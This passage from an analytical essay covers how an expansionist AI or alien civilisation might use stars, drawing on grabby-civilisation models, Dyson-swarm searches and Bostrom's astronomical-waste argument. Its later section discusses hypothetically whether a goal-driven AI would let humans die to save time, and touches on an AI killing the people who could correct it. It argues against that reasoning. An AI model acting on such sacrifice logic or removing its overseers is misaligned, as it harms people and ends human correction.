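In the same discussion, Wei Dai suggested that competing regions might concentrate their resources on their borders and leave their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said someone would need to build a model to find out. He later put more weight on coordination, arguing in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that our descendants' treatment of their environment will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

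An AI might meet that condition more easily than a human civilisation. If every copy had the same goal and passed it on without errors, there would be no differences for selection to act on. The copies wouldn't need to negotiate across light-years, because they would all want the same outcome. But if the goal were "keep my own colony growing", even perfect copies would compete.

### Grabby civilisations

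Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, modelled competition between whole civilisations. They call a civilisation grabby if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it holds and gives way only to another grabby civilisation. The model has three parameters: how steeply the chance of one appearing rises with time, how common they are, and how fast they expand.

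The first parameter comes from the idea that evolution must complete several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one such step by time T is proportional to T, and the chance of completing n of them in order is proportional to

Tⁿ.

With six steps, a planet with twice as much time has 64 times the chance.

Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n. If a planet completes its hard steps in time, the gaps before, between and after them should be about equal on average. Earth's window for developing complex life is about 5.4 billion years, including the time still left, so with e steps each gap should last 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and treating that period as one gap gives an e of 12.5. Doing the same with the roughly 1.1 billion years that remain gives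 3.9. For large regions of space, Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a cautious middle value of n and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

This power law makes it surprising that humans appeared so early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long. A planet that stayed habitable ten times as long as Earth would have a million times the chance of completing six steps. Most advanced life should therefore appear in the distant future. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans are among the earliest 1 percent in nearly every version of the calculation.

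Hanson and colleagues argue that humanity's early appearance in the universe's history makes sense if expansionist, or "grabby", civilisations will soon fill the universe. No empty space would then be left for later life to arise in, so anyone who sees an empty sky, as we do, must have appeared before that happens.

Our date also gives the second parameter. They assume that grabby civilisations typically appear around now, since humans might soon become one. The more common such civilisations are, the sooner they fill the universe and the earlier the typical one must appear. The estimate doesn't require humans to ever expand, just as someone on a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high they think they could jump, without jumping.

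The estimate of expansion speed is based on the fact that astronomers haven't noticed any transformed regions of the sky. If grabby civilisations expanded slowly, their light would reach most observers long before they did, and many of their territories would look larger than the full Moon. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light, so few observers see them before they arrive. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the evidence badly, and the paper's estimate is more than half the speed of light.

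Using these parameters, they simulated up to 100 million possible births at random places, with dates drawn from the power law, and removed any that fell inside an earlier civilisation's territory. In the results, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and about one appears for every million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

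### A finite share of an endless universe

Each grabby civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density Hanson and colleagues assume, that many galaxies would fill a sphere with a radius of between 230 million and 1.5 billion light-years. Even the larger sphere is less than a thousandth of the volume that Ord calculates an AI could reach without rivals, and the smaller one is about three millionths of it.

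An infinite universe would contain infinitely many rival civilisations, but each would still have a finite share of the resources. That limit would remain even if dark energy faded and the event horizon disappeared, because other civilisations would already occupy the distant galaxies. An AI could then get more only by fighting those civilisations or trading with them.

If the reachable universe contains 10^22 stars, even the smallest share would still give the AI about 3 × 10^16. The smaller total doesn't change the result of the net-yield test.

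We can't use the grabby model to predict whether such an AI would leave the Sun shining, because the model assumes that grabby civilisations visibly change the space they hold and doesn't derive how they use stars. Hanson and colleagues support the assumption by pointing out that using a place's resources usually changes how it looks.

### The advantage of starting first

The physicist S. Jay Olson had already built similar models without the hard-steps power law. His *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015) assumes that aggressive expanders appear at random and spread at a fixed speed. One reason he gives for such expansion is an accident with a self-improving AI that finds no reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy.

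Olson's model also includes a delay between the first probe's arrival and the visible use of resources. In the main example, probes travel at half the speed of light and the delay is 100 million years. The civilisation gains control of 2.5 percent of the matter in its territory and converts half of that into radiation every 10 billion years. Olson chose these figures for illustration, so his model, like the grabby model, doesn't show how an AI would use its stars.

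In this example, a civilisation that appears very early can expect several hundred times as much volume as one that appears today. The later civilisation still ends up with about 300 times the volume of the Virgo supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own.

Olson also compares two strategies. One spreads at 50 percent of the speed of light and takes 10 million years to put local matter to use, while the other spreads at 52 percent and takes 100 million years. The faster strategy gains more for civilisations that start early. For those that start later, when space is more crowded, the strategy that uses local matter sooner does better. The model counts territory only once its owner has put the matter to use, so this result would weaken if a few probes were enough to hold a galaxy.

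What if we could already see a rival? Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, assumes that both civilisations expand at the same speed and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps all of it. Suppose that light from the rival's first expansion is reaching us just as we set out. If we both travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, the rival has already covered a fraction v of the distance between us. We then meet in the middle of what remains, so the share of the original distance that we get is

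(1 − v) / 2.

The table applies his formulas to a rival that started 3 billion light-years away. Volumes are in cubes a billion light-years on a side.

| Speed of both (share of light speed) | How far we get towards the rival (light-years) | Our final volume | Share of what we would get alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.05 billion | 290 | 55% |
| 60% | 600 million | 1,150 | 27% |
| 75% | 375 million | 1,350 | 16% |
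| 90% | 150 million | 910 | 6% |
| 99% | 15 million | 120 | 0.6% |

Faster travel helps us only up to about 75 percent of the speed of light. Beyond that, we lose more to the rival's head start than we gain from the extra speed. The rival's distance makes little difference. Over a wide range of speeds, our final volume is only about twice as large if the rival is 8 billion light-years away, the greatest plausible distance, as it is if the rival is just outside our supercluster.

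Two visible rivals can block our expansion in every direction. If both are 3 billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, this happens at speeds above about 76 percent of the speed of light.

### How reliable are the numbers?

The grabby model's numbers depend heavily on the number of hard steps. If there were only one or two, and if planets of small, long-lived stars were rarely habitable, our appearing this early would need no special explanation. These planets may well be poor places for life, because they tend to suffer from flares and to keep one side always facing the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems rule them out only if advanced life must develop much as it did on Earth. Life on ocean worlds, for example, might avoid most of the problems. They also find that our early appearance would still need explaining unless nearly all small stars were excluded.

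They acknowledge that the power law is only an approximation and fits worst if humans are among the first civilisations to appear. The model's estimates of the longest waits and largest territories would then be the least reliable.

Olson gets finite territories without the power law by basing the rate at which civilisations appear on how fast Earth-like planets form. In his main example, a civilisation that starts today gets a volume within the grabby model's range. But he chose a frequency of civilisations that produces convenient timescales, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. If no other expanding civilisation exists, an AI's territory could extend to the event horizon.

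A second doubt concerns reasoning from our own existence. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, describes two ways to do it. The self-sampling assumption treats humanity as a random draw from all similar civilisations, so it favours theories in which we are typical. The self-indication assumption favours theories that make it more likely for us to exist at all. Using the second, he calculates that the chance of at least one expanding civilisation being visible from here is

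1 − v³/c³,

where v is the common speed of expansion and c the speed of light. At half the speed of light the chance is 87.5 percent, and at 90 percent it is only 27 percent.

The same assumption makes slow expansion seem much more likely, because slow expanders leave more empty space for civilisations like ours. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, find that the assumption divides the prior probability of each expansion speed by the cube of that speed. Someone who thought 10 percent and 90 percent of the speed of light equally likely should become 99.9 percent confident of the lower speed. The assumption also lowers the estimated chance that a civilisation like ours survives to expand.

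A perfect survey that found no expanding civilisations would cancel the shift in speed, but not the shift in our chance of expanding. Olson and Ord also suggest a nearer-term test. If engineers find it easy to build spacecraft much faster than the assumption predicts, we should doubt the assumption or the way Olson and Ord applied it.

Expansion speed has a large effect on an AI's share. In the grabby model, the size of a typical territory is proportional to the cube of that speed, so each territory would be 125 times smaller if civilisations expanded at 10 percent of the speed of light instead of 50 percent.

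Both models also assume that all expanding civilisations travel at about the same speed. Olson argues that they would all face a similar practical limit, somewhere between 20 percent of the speed of light, which engineers are already aiming for, and the speed of light itself. But a civilisation at the top of that range could cover more than 100 times as much volume in a given time as one at the bottom. The assumption is more plausible if all expanders have perfected their technology, since extra energy adds very little speed near the speed of light.

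### When would rivals make an AI hurry?

If an AI with distant alien rivals sets out a year late and both sides travel at half the speed of light, they meet a quarter of a light-year closer to the AI's starting point. For the larger and smaller territories above, the AI loses between about one part in 2 billion and one part in 300 million of its share, compared with one part in 5 billion for an AI without rivals.

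But an AI with rivals loses fewer stars by waiting, because its territory is so much smaller. A year's delay loses it roughly 90 million to 4 billion stars, compared with about 2 trillion for an AI on its own. An AI with a linear goal that expected distant rivals would therefore give up less by pausing to spare people or the Sun. Rivals would make the pause matter slightly more to an AI that values resources by their logarithm, but a month's delay would still lose it less than one part in 3 billion.

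A rival AI in the Solar System is much more dangerous, because the AI with the faster probes could reach almost every distant star first. Suppose one AI launches its probes at 99.5 percent of the speed of light, while the other spends an extra year gathering energy and launches at 99.98 percent. If the probes survive, the later ones will overtake the earlier ones after about 200 light-years. Each AI would therefore have reason to build its swarm as fast as possible and use far more energy on launches than a lone AI would.

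Even this race wouldn't necessarily use up the Sun's mass, because by the time an AI had spent 10,000 years taking the Sun apart, probes launched at the start could be nearly 10,000 light-years away. The mass would matter more if the AIs fought over the Solar System, since each might take the mass for defence or to keep it from the other. They would have less reason to hurry if they could agree how to divide the stars and check that both kept to the agreement.

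Rivals could also undermine a plan to store the Sun's fuel until the universe cools. If an AI expected aliens to take everything it owned 2 billion years from now, it would have to use its fuel by then instead of keeping it for a trillion years. Waiting until just before they arrived would let it erase only about 14 percent more bits per joule than it could today. If it expected to lose only stars near its border, it would use those first. For an AI that started here, the border would be hundreds of millions of light-years away, so the Sun would be one of the safest places to keep fuel.

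## Does the sky show stars being used up?

Astronomers have found no star that anyone is clearly using up. One recent search picked out seven possible cases among five million stars. Follow-up work traced the odd infrared light of two to background galaxies and cast doubt on the other five. The lack of clear cases is weak evidence about what an AI from Earth would do, because the sky would look the same if nobody else had ever built such an AI.

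### Why an enclosed star would glow

Whatever machines do with a star's light, nearly all of its energy ends up as heat, and in space they can only get rid of heat by radiating it. If a complete swarm at distance d from a star sends the star's whole output L outward as heat, its temperature is

T = [L / (4πd²σ)]^(1/4),

where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. Around the Sun, a swarm at Earth's distance would be at about 390 kelvin and one at Mercury's distance at about 630. An object at temperature T glows most strongly at a wavelength of roughly 2,900/T micrometres, so these swarms would shine mainly at 7.4 and 4.6 micrometres, in the infrared. The Sun itself is brightest at about 0.5 micrometres, which is visible light.

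Even a partial swarm would be easy to detect in infrared. If collectors at 300 kelvin caught a tenth of a Sun-like star's light, the star would look only 10 percent dimmer to the eye but about 60 times brighter at 12 micrometres.

In June 2025, about 25 researchers met at MIT to discuss how to find vast artificial minds that run on this kind of power. The meeting's report, *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026), calls waste heat the most robust sign of such a mind. But it warns that a mind could store some of its energy or send it elsewhere, which would make the mind look weaker than it is.

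### The searches

The G-HAT survey used infrared data from the WISE space telescope to look for galaxies whose inhabitants had turned much of the starlight into heat. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) reports that the survey found no obvious case. This counts against civilisations that use most of the stars in a galaxy, but a galaxy with one enclosed star in a million would have looked normal.

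Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, looks at individual stars. In its first study, the project examined more than 100 million of them and concluded that, in the best case, no more than about 1 in 100,000 could have a partial swarm. The true share could be zero, since dust produces the same glow. If the same limit held throughout the Milky Way, which has at least 100 billion stars, there could still be a million swarms.

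The second study, *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), combined WISE data with two catalogues of visible and near-infrared light. The team calculated how 265 ordinary stars would look with swarms of different sizes and temperatures, which gave 220,745 models. The modelled swarms caught at least a tenth of the star's light and had temperatures of 100 to 700 kelvin. The table shows how many stars remained after each step.

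| Step | Stars left |
|---|---|
| In all three catalogues and within about 980 light-years | About 5 million |
| Detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres | About 320,000 |
| Brightness close to that of a model | 11,243 |
| Not in a dusty nebula, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, variability or unreliable data | 5,137 |
| Strong enough infrared signal | 368 |
| Passed inspection by eye | 7 |

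Most of the 361 stars that failed the last step were blends, in which light from a neighbouring object had mixed with the star's own. The seven that passed are all M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Suazo and colleagues labelled them A to G and said it was premature to conclude that any had a swarm. Dust was a possible explanation, but nobody had seen a dust disc that bright around an M dwarf without signs that the star was young.

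### What the seven candidates turned out to be

*Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. M dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves that we can detect, but many distant galaxies do. Ren and colleagues suggested that galaxies full of hot dust, which are faint in visible light but bright in infrared, might explain all seven candidates.

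The James Webb Space Telescope observed candidates D and E in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report a galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, star D supplies about 2 percent of the light and star E about 10 percent. A swarm would be too close to its star for the telescope to separate them, so the rest of the infrared light must come from the galaxies. WISE missed the galaxies because its images blur together objects within 6 to 12 arcseconds of each other.

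*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports significant contamination of candidates B and C, suggestive evidence of it for A and marginal evidence for F. It found no obvious contamination in D, but the Webb telescope has now shown a galaxy there. A clean result from older images therefore doesn't rule out a galaxy.

Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, studied the seven candidates and three weaker ones and found that the stars are typical M dwarfs, with no sign of youth in the available spectra.

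Suazo and colleagues had expected background galaxies to affect only about two stars in their sample. They estimated the chance of a suitable galaxy lying almost directly behind a star at about 1 in 90,000, and applied it to the 200,000 stars with a clear infrared signal. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some stars may have had a clear signal only because of a galaxy behind them, so the original estimate could be too low. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 cases, but this is an overestimate because other steps in the search would have removed some of them.

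Hot, dusty galaxies may still not explain every candidate. Explaining all seven would require at least one such galaxy for every two square degrees of sky, about 15 times as many as astronomers have counted at the distances where they are most common. Zackrisson and colleagues reply that those counts include only brighter galaxies and that there should be many more faint ones.

### Used-up stars that nobody would notice

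These searches would miss some of the stars that matter most to this question. Project Hephaistos starts from visible stars, so it can't find one that a swarm hides completely. The last comparable search for complete swarms, in 2009, covered about a thirtieth as many objects as the 320,000 in the table. A star that someone had taken apart and stored as cold gas would be even harder to find, because it would give off no starlight and little heat.

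Old swarms may also disappear. Curtis and colleagues cite a calculation that collectors without active steering would start colliding in as little as a few orbits. The debris would eventually grind itself into dust and leave little trace, so a search would find only swarms that somebody still maintains.

### Perhaps nobody is there yet

The simplest explanation for the lack of clear cases is that no civilisation close enough to see has started using stars. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of the signs of technology astronomers could look for, shows how much time other civilisations have had. At a tenth of the speed of light, a traveller could cross the Milky Way in a million years, so there has been time for 4,500 crossings since Earth formed. By one estimate, three quarters of the stars in the part of the galaxy best suited to life are older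 than the Sun.

Some scientists resolve the Fermi paradox by concluding that we are alone. Vidal and colleagues reject this conclusion because people have hardly begun to look for probes or other traces. Their argument is stronger for small probes than for swarms, because the searches above would probably have detected swarms enclosing a large share of the stars in our part of the galaxy.

An empty-looking sky also fits the grabby model, in which most observers see nothing until shortly before the expanders arrive.

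### Perhaps advanced civilisations don't need whole stars

A civilisation might exist but not want that much energy. Kopparapu and colleagues (2024) considered a world of 30 billion people, all with a high standard of living, that ran on solar power. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, they concluded that such a world would need much less energy than its planet receives in sunlight. For example, if each person used 10 kilowatts, about four times today's world average, the total would be 3 × 10^14 watts. That is less than 0.2 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth and less than a trillionth of the Sun's output.

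A civilisation powered by solar panels on its own planet would be very hard to see. Even if the panels covered 23 percent of the land on a planet 30 light-years away, a large future space telescope would need several hundred hours to detect them reliably. But this estimate assumes a stable population whose needs level off, while an expansionist AI's needs would keep growing.

John Smart's transcension hypothesis (2012) offers a different explanation for why advanced civilisations would stay small. He proposed that they turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computing, instead of spreading across space. This wouldn't necessarily protect their own stars. An AI that never left the Solar System might still want the Sun's energy and matter for its computers, and a distant observer would see only one odd star among billions.

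The main objection to both ideas is that one exception would be enough to fill the sky. Suppose each civilisation independently has a 1 percent chance of wanting to expand without limit. If there have been 1,000 civilisations within range, the chance that none wanted to is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. With ten civilisations, it is about 90 percent. The objection is therefore strong only if civilisations are common, or if some split into many groups that choose for themselves.

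A civilisation might also prefer a richer source of energy than stars. The MIT workshop focused on the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies, where infalling gas can shine very brightly. In one example, the gas gives off 10^37 watts, as much as 26 billion Suns. However, Curtis and colleagues suggest that a civilisation might begin with its own star and move on to nearby stars or smaller black holes before it reached the centre. In that case, it would still use the local star. The centre of our galaxy is also about 26,000 light-years from Earth, and on the workshop's figures the black hole there now gives off only a few hundred times as much power as the Sun.

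### Perhaps they expand quietly

Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, proposes a "quiet expansion filter" in a preprint from June 2026. His argument depends on a threshold he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. A civilisation crosses it when its AI systems can run, repair and extend industry beyond the home planet with little help from living beings. He guesses humanity is 50 to 200 years from crossing it.

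Past the threshold, sending probes takes few resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10^13 joules of kinetic energy, which a perfect solar collector of one square kilometre near Earth would gather in about nine hours. A civilisation that launched one probe a year could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years in 10,000 years. If each probe made two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion sites after a few million years.

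Ivliev expects at least some civilisations to do this as insurance. Let p be the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys everything at home, V the value the civilisation places on its survival, and c the share of its energy that backups would take. Backups are then worthwhile if

pV > c.

He concludes that old civilisations past the threshold probably never arose close enough to reach us, since otherwise we would expect to find their probes. He also concludes that a successful expansion would be hard to see, because cautious machines would stay small, hibernate for long periods, limit their copying and avoid living worlds.

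This challenges the grabby model's assumption that expansion is visible. If expansion isn't visible, an unchanged sky is much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding, and the model loses its main reason for expecting expansion to be fast. But quiet expanders that avoided living worlds would leave room for later civilisations to arise, so their existence wouldn't explain why humans appeared so early.

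Another weakness is that the insurance argument supports some backups, but not endless expansion. If each site had an independent 10 percent chance of destruction over a billion years, ten backups would reduce the chance of losing everything to 1 in 100 billion. Ivliev's objection to theories in which nobody expands also applies to his own, because a single civilisation that wanted whole stars would expand visibly. His first conclusion avoids that problem, but if no old civilisation exists nearby, we don't need quiet expansion to explain what we see.

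Ivliev acknowledges that the idea is also hard to test, because quiet expansion looks much like no expansion. He suggests searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits for small, inactive machines.

### How much does this tell us about an AI from Earth?

A quiet expander sends probes for safety or knowledge and has little use for a whole star. An expansionist AI wants the star's energy, so it would have trouble staying quiet. It could hide by storing the star's fuel or beaming its waste heat away from observers, but either way it would change the star.

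The lack of clear cases should make us slightly less confident that such AIs use up stars. How much less depends on how likely it is that others have built one where we could see the results. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that these AIs use up stars and that they leave them alone. Let q be the chance that at least one has existed within view for long enough, and suppose that we would certainly notice if it used up stars. After finding nothing, the probability that they use up stars is

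(1 − q) / (2 − q).

The probability falls from 50 to 47 percent if q is 10 percent, and from 50 to 9 percent if q is 90 percent. Nobody knows q, and gaps in the searches should make the real change smaller in both cases.

The Sun's survival adds less evidence than it seems to, because nobody would be here to ask the question if an AI from elsewhere had taken the Sun apart billions of years ago. A single confirmed swarm around a star would be much stronger evidence than all the searches so far, since it would show that someone could enclose a star and wanted to.

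## What role do resource limits play in arguments about the long-run future?

Many arguments about the long-run future start from the amount of matter and energy within reach, and an AI built to pursue human values might act on them. Most of these arguments depend on the supply being very large, but few depend on whether it is finite. A limit matters most in arguments for hurrying, because delay wastes resources only if they cannot be replaced later.

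### Lives lost per second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could have lived if humanity had settled space sooner. He counted only the Virgo supercluster, because other civilisations are more likely to have taken part of any larger region. He assumed that it has 10^13 stars, that each star could power a computer doing 10^42 operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10^17 operations per second. The supercluster could then support

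10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

human minds at once. If a life lasts a century, every century of delay loses about 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. Even if only biological humans count, with 10 billion around an average star, the loss is more than 10^13 lives per second.

These numbers seem to make speed more important than anything else, but Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more. Suppose that a delay of D years would raise the chance of humanity ever settling space by Δp, and that the resources would go to waste at a steady rate over L years. Even if success were otherwise almost certain, the delay would be worthwhile when

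Δp > D / L.

Bostrom says that reducing the risk of failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, which implies that each year of delay loses less than a billionth of the future's potential value. If value were instead lost at the rate Ord gives for galaxies becoming unreachable, the same reduction in risk would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

The right-hand side of the formula, D/L, is the share of the resources that a delay wastes. If the supply were endless and never decayed, that share would be zero, and a civilisation that started late could still do everything it had planned. If an unlimited supply were available at once, the civilisation could also make up for the delay by supporting more people later. Extinction would still end everything, so there would still be a reason to favour safety but no longer a reason to hurry. Bostrom sets aside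 the separate problem of comparing infinite totals. An endless universe that took time to reach would be an intermediate case if its stars burned out as ours do, because each region would lose fuel before anyone arrived.

According to a reference entry of the same name, writers on the long-run future usually use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion, rather than the loss from delay. Failed or flawed expansion can cause that loss even without a limit on resources.

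Speed matters more on the view that we should mainly help people who already exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom calculates that, on this view, extinction would be a disaster on a similar scale to world poverty or disease, because each living person would lose about 40 years of life on average. But he thinks there is at least a 1 percent chance that some people alive today will live long enough to benefit from space settlement. They would have a reason to hurry, since they could die of old age first.

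How far people would need to expand depends on how much energy one person can benefit from. Sharing the Sun's output equally among 8 billion people would give each of them over 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses now. If a person's wellbeing levels off before that point, the Sun is enough for everyone alive today.

### Would a benevolent AI sacrifice people to save time?

Bostrom's estimates lead to a problem, called the astronomical sacrifice dilemma, even for an AI that does what its developers want. Suppose they tell a superintelligence to use the energy of the reachable universe to create as much human value as possible. If each second of delay loses 10^29 potential lives, a delay of 10^-19 seconds loses more lives than there are people on Earth. On the biological estimate, a delay of less than a thousandth of a second is enough to lose that many. If looking after people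 slowed the AI down at all, letting them die might serve its goal better.

Caring about future generations normally gives us a reason to protect the present one, because future people will be our descendants. But an AI that could raise children from stored embryos or run digital minds wouldn't need anyone now alive.

Many people would reject the sacrifice because they think it is wrong to kill people to benefit others who might exist later. An AI whose idea of human value included that rule would look after people first. The dilemma therefore arises mainly for an AI that aims to increase total value by any means.

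Another objection is that the same reasoning can be repeated forever. If the AI sacrifices today's people for a larger future, it could later sacrifice that future for a still larger one, and nobody would ever enjoy the result. The usual reply is that the reachable universe is finite and its energy will run out, so the AI must at some last stage use what it has collected. This reply works only if there is such a limit, because in an endless universe with no deadline, waiting another century could always give the AI more stars, and an AI that always waited would create nothing.

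By Bostrom's own reasoning, the AI also has a reason to be patient. By the earlier estimate, moving everyone into shelters would take less than a month, and the delay would lose less than 2 × 10^-11 of the reachable galaxies. It would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome by two in 100 billion. If the AI had misunderstood human values, killing everyone who could correct it would probably reduce its chance of finding out by much more than that.

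If unlimited resources were available immediately, the AI could look after everyone and still expand as fast as it liked. If they took time to reach, they would help less, because stars would still burn out while the AI waited.

### Staying on Earth or settling space

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Baum and colleagues divide the possible futures of civilisation into four types:

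- Status quo: civilisation stays broadly as it is now.
- Catastrophe: one or more events do it serious harm.
- Technological transformation: a radical new technology puts it on a fundamentally different course.
- Astronomical: it expands beyond Earth into the parts of space it can reach.

"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" describes four types of future: a continued status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation, and expansion into space. It finds that the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because of slow astronomical changes such as those in the Sun, while several versions of the other three seem possible. Only expansion into space needs other stars. An expansionist AI could produce both a catastrophe for people and expansion into space for its own machines.

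Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calculates how much the case for longtermism depends on whether humanity settles space. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. To test the objection that nobody can predict those effects, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Spending it on public health buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, while spending it on preventing extinction raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10^-14.

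That second figure is deliberately low. Tarsney assumes that if everyone spent a thousand years working only to improve the chance of survival, they could raise it by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of that work.

The benefit may not last, because humanity could survive the thousand years and die out later. If it died out early, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. After either event, it would no longer matter whether the money had saved humanity. Let r be the yearly rate of such cancelling events. The chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt), so the expected value of the spending is

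p ∫ [vₑ + vₛ · n(st)] e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the increase in the chance of survival, vₑ is the value produced on Earth each year, vₛ is the value produced around each settled star each year, and n(st) is the number of stars that settlers travelling at speed s have reached. Tarsney starts the clock a thousand years from now. He assumes that settlers travel at 10 percent of the speed of light and that an average star supports 300 million people.

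He calls this the cubic growth model because the volume within reach grows as t³. In his steady state model, people never leave the Solar System, so the term for other stars disappears. The table shows the ratio of the good done by spending on extinction risk to the good done by spending on public health.

| Average time between cancelling events | If humanity settles space | If humanity stays in the Solar System |
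|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If humanity settles space, preventing extinction does more good as long as r, the yearly rate of cancelling events, is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, r must be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney considers this second limit very demanding, since another intelligent species might well evolve on Earth more often than that.

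Other stars matter a great deal in this model, but the most distant ones hardly matter. With one cancelling event every 100,000 years, 99 percent of the expected value comes in roughly the first million years. By then, the settlers have travelled only about 100,000 light-years and are still within the Milky Way, so whether the universe beyond is finite or endless makes almost no difference. Tarsney ignores the expansion of space for a similar reason, because if anything that happens after a billion years affects the result, preventing extinction is already the better choice.

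An unlimited supply of resources available at once would make a much bigger difference than resources gained gradually by settling space. Under a constant risk r, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−rt), which eventually shrinks faster than the resources from settlement grow, at a rate of t³. The risk therefore eventually outweighs the gains from settlement, but it can't outweigh the gains from resources that people could use on the first day.

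Tarsney also allows for uncertainty about his assumptions. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that cancelling events come no more than once in a million years. These chances are enough to make preventing extinction about 47 times as good as public health, even if the outlook is poor in every other case. But nearly all the value comes from a one-in-a-million possibility. On some plausible assumptions, the argument depends on probabilities of 10^-18 or less, and Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to worry about basing decisions on them.

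### Continuing risk and small populations

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that large estimates of the future's value neglect continuing risk and limits on population. A simple calculation shows why continuing risk matters. Suppose that humanity has the same chance q of dying out in every century, and that each century it survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − q) + v(1 − q)² + v(1 − q)³ + … = v(1 − q)/q.

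If each century is worth v and carries an extinction risk of q, removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk raises the expected value of the future to v/q, a gain of exactly v. For example, if q is 20 percent, the future is worth four centuries, and making this century perfectly safe raises that to five. At that level of risk, humanity has only about a 1 in 5 billion chance of surviving 100 centuries, so a supply of resources that could last a trillion years would be worth little more than one that lasted 10,000.

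This calculation gives every century the same value, but later centuries would be worth more if humanity were settling space. In Tarsney's cubic model, the value of the settled stars is proportional to 1/r⁴ over much of the range, where r is the long-run risk, so reducing that risk to a tenth makes the future about 10,000 times as valuable. The expected value would still be finite in an endless universe, as long as the risk stayed constant.

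Those who value the future enormously often reply that we live in a "time of perils", when the risk is unusually high but will later fall. Tarsney calls this idea plausible but highly speculative, and cites a 2022 work by Thorstad that argues against it. Spreading to other stars would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but it might do little against engineered diseases, nuclear war or a hostile AI. New technologies could also bring new dangers, as they did in the last century.

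A separate problem is that population may stay well below the limit set by resources. Bostrom multiplies the number of stars by the number of people each could support, which gives only the largest possible population. If humanity spread through the supercluster but people had small families, there might be 10 billion people instead of 10^23, and the estimate would be 10 trillion times too high. Extra resources, limited or not, would not increase the population because people would already have far more than they used.

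That objection is weaker for digital minds, which could be easy to copy. It also doesn't apply to an expansionist AI, because it could use a star without adding anyone to the population.

### Does value keep rising with resources?

Bostrom's estimate counts the trillionth life as much as the first. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask whether we should value the future that way. Their scale assigns 0 to extinction and 1 to a future as good as humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well. A future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a 50–50 gamble between extinction and a future that scores 1.

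Moorhouse and MacAskill use the example of a "common-sense utopia", in which 100 billion people live happily and freely on Earth or elsewhere in the Solar System. If value is linear in resources, this future achieves almost none of the value it could. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On a linear view, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would also be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this can seem fanatical.

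Putting a ceiling on value would avoid this result, but they argue that most views with a ceiling are also hard to satisfy. Suppose the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and because a very short section of a curve is almost straight, the view would in practice treat value as linear.

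Whether this works depends on the shape of the curve. Let B be the amount of good that aliens have produced, x the amount that humanity adds, and K a constant that sets the scale. If the value of a total R is R/(R + K), humanity adds

Kx / [(B + K)(B + K + x)],

which is nearly proportional to x when B is much larger than x. But with the formula that described a bounded goal earlier, 1 − e^(−R/K), humanity adds

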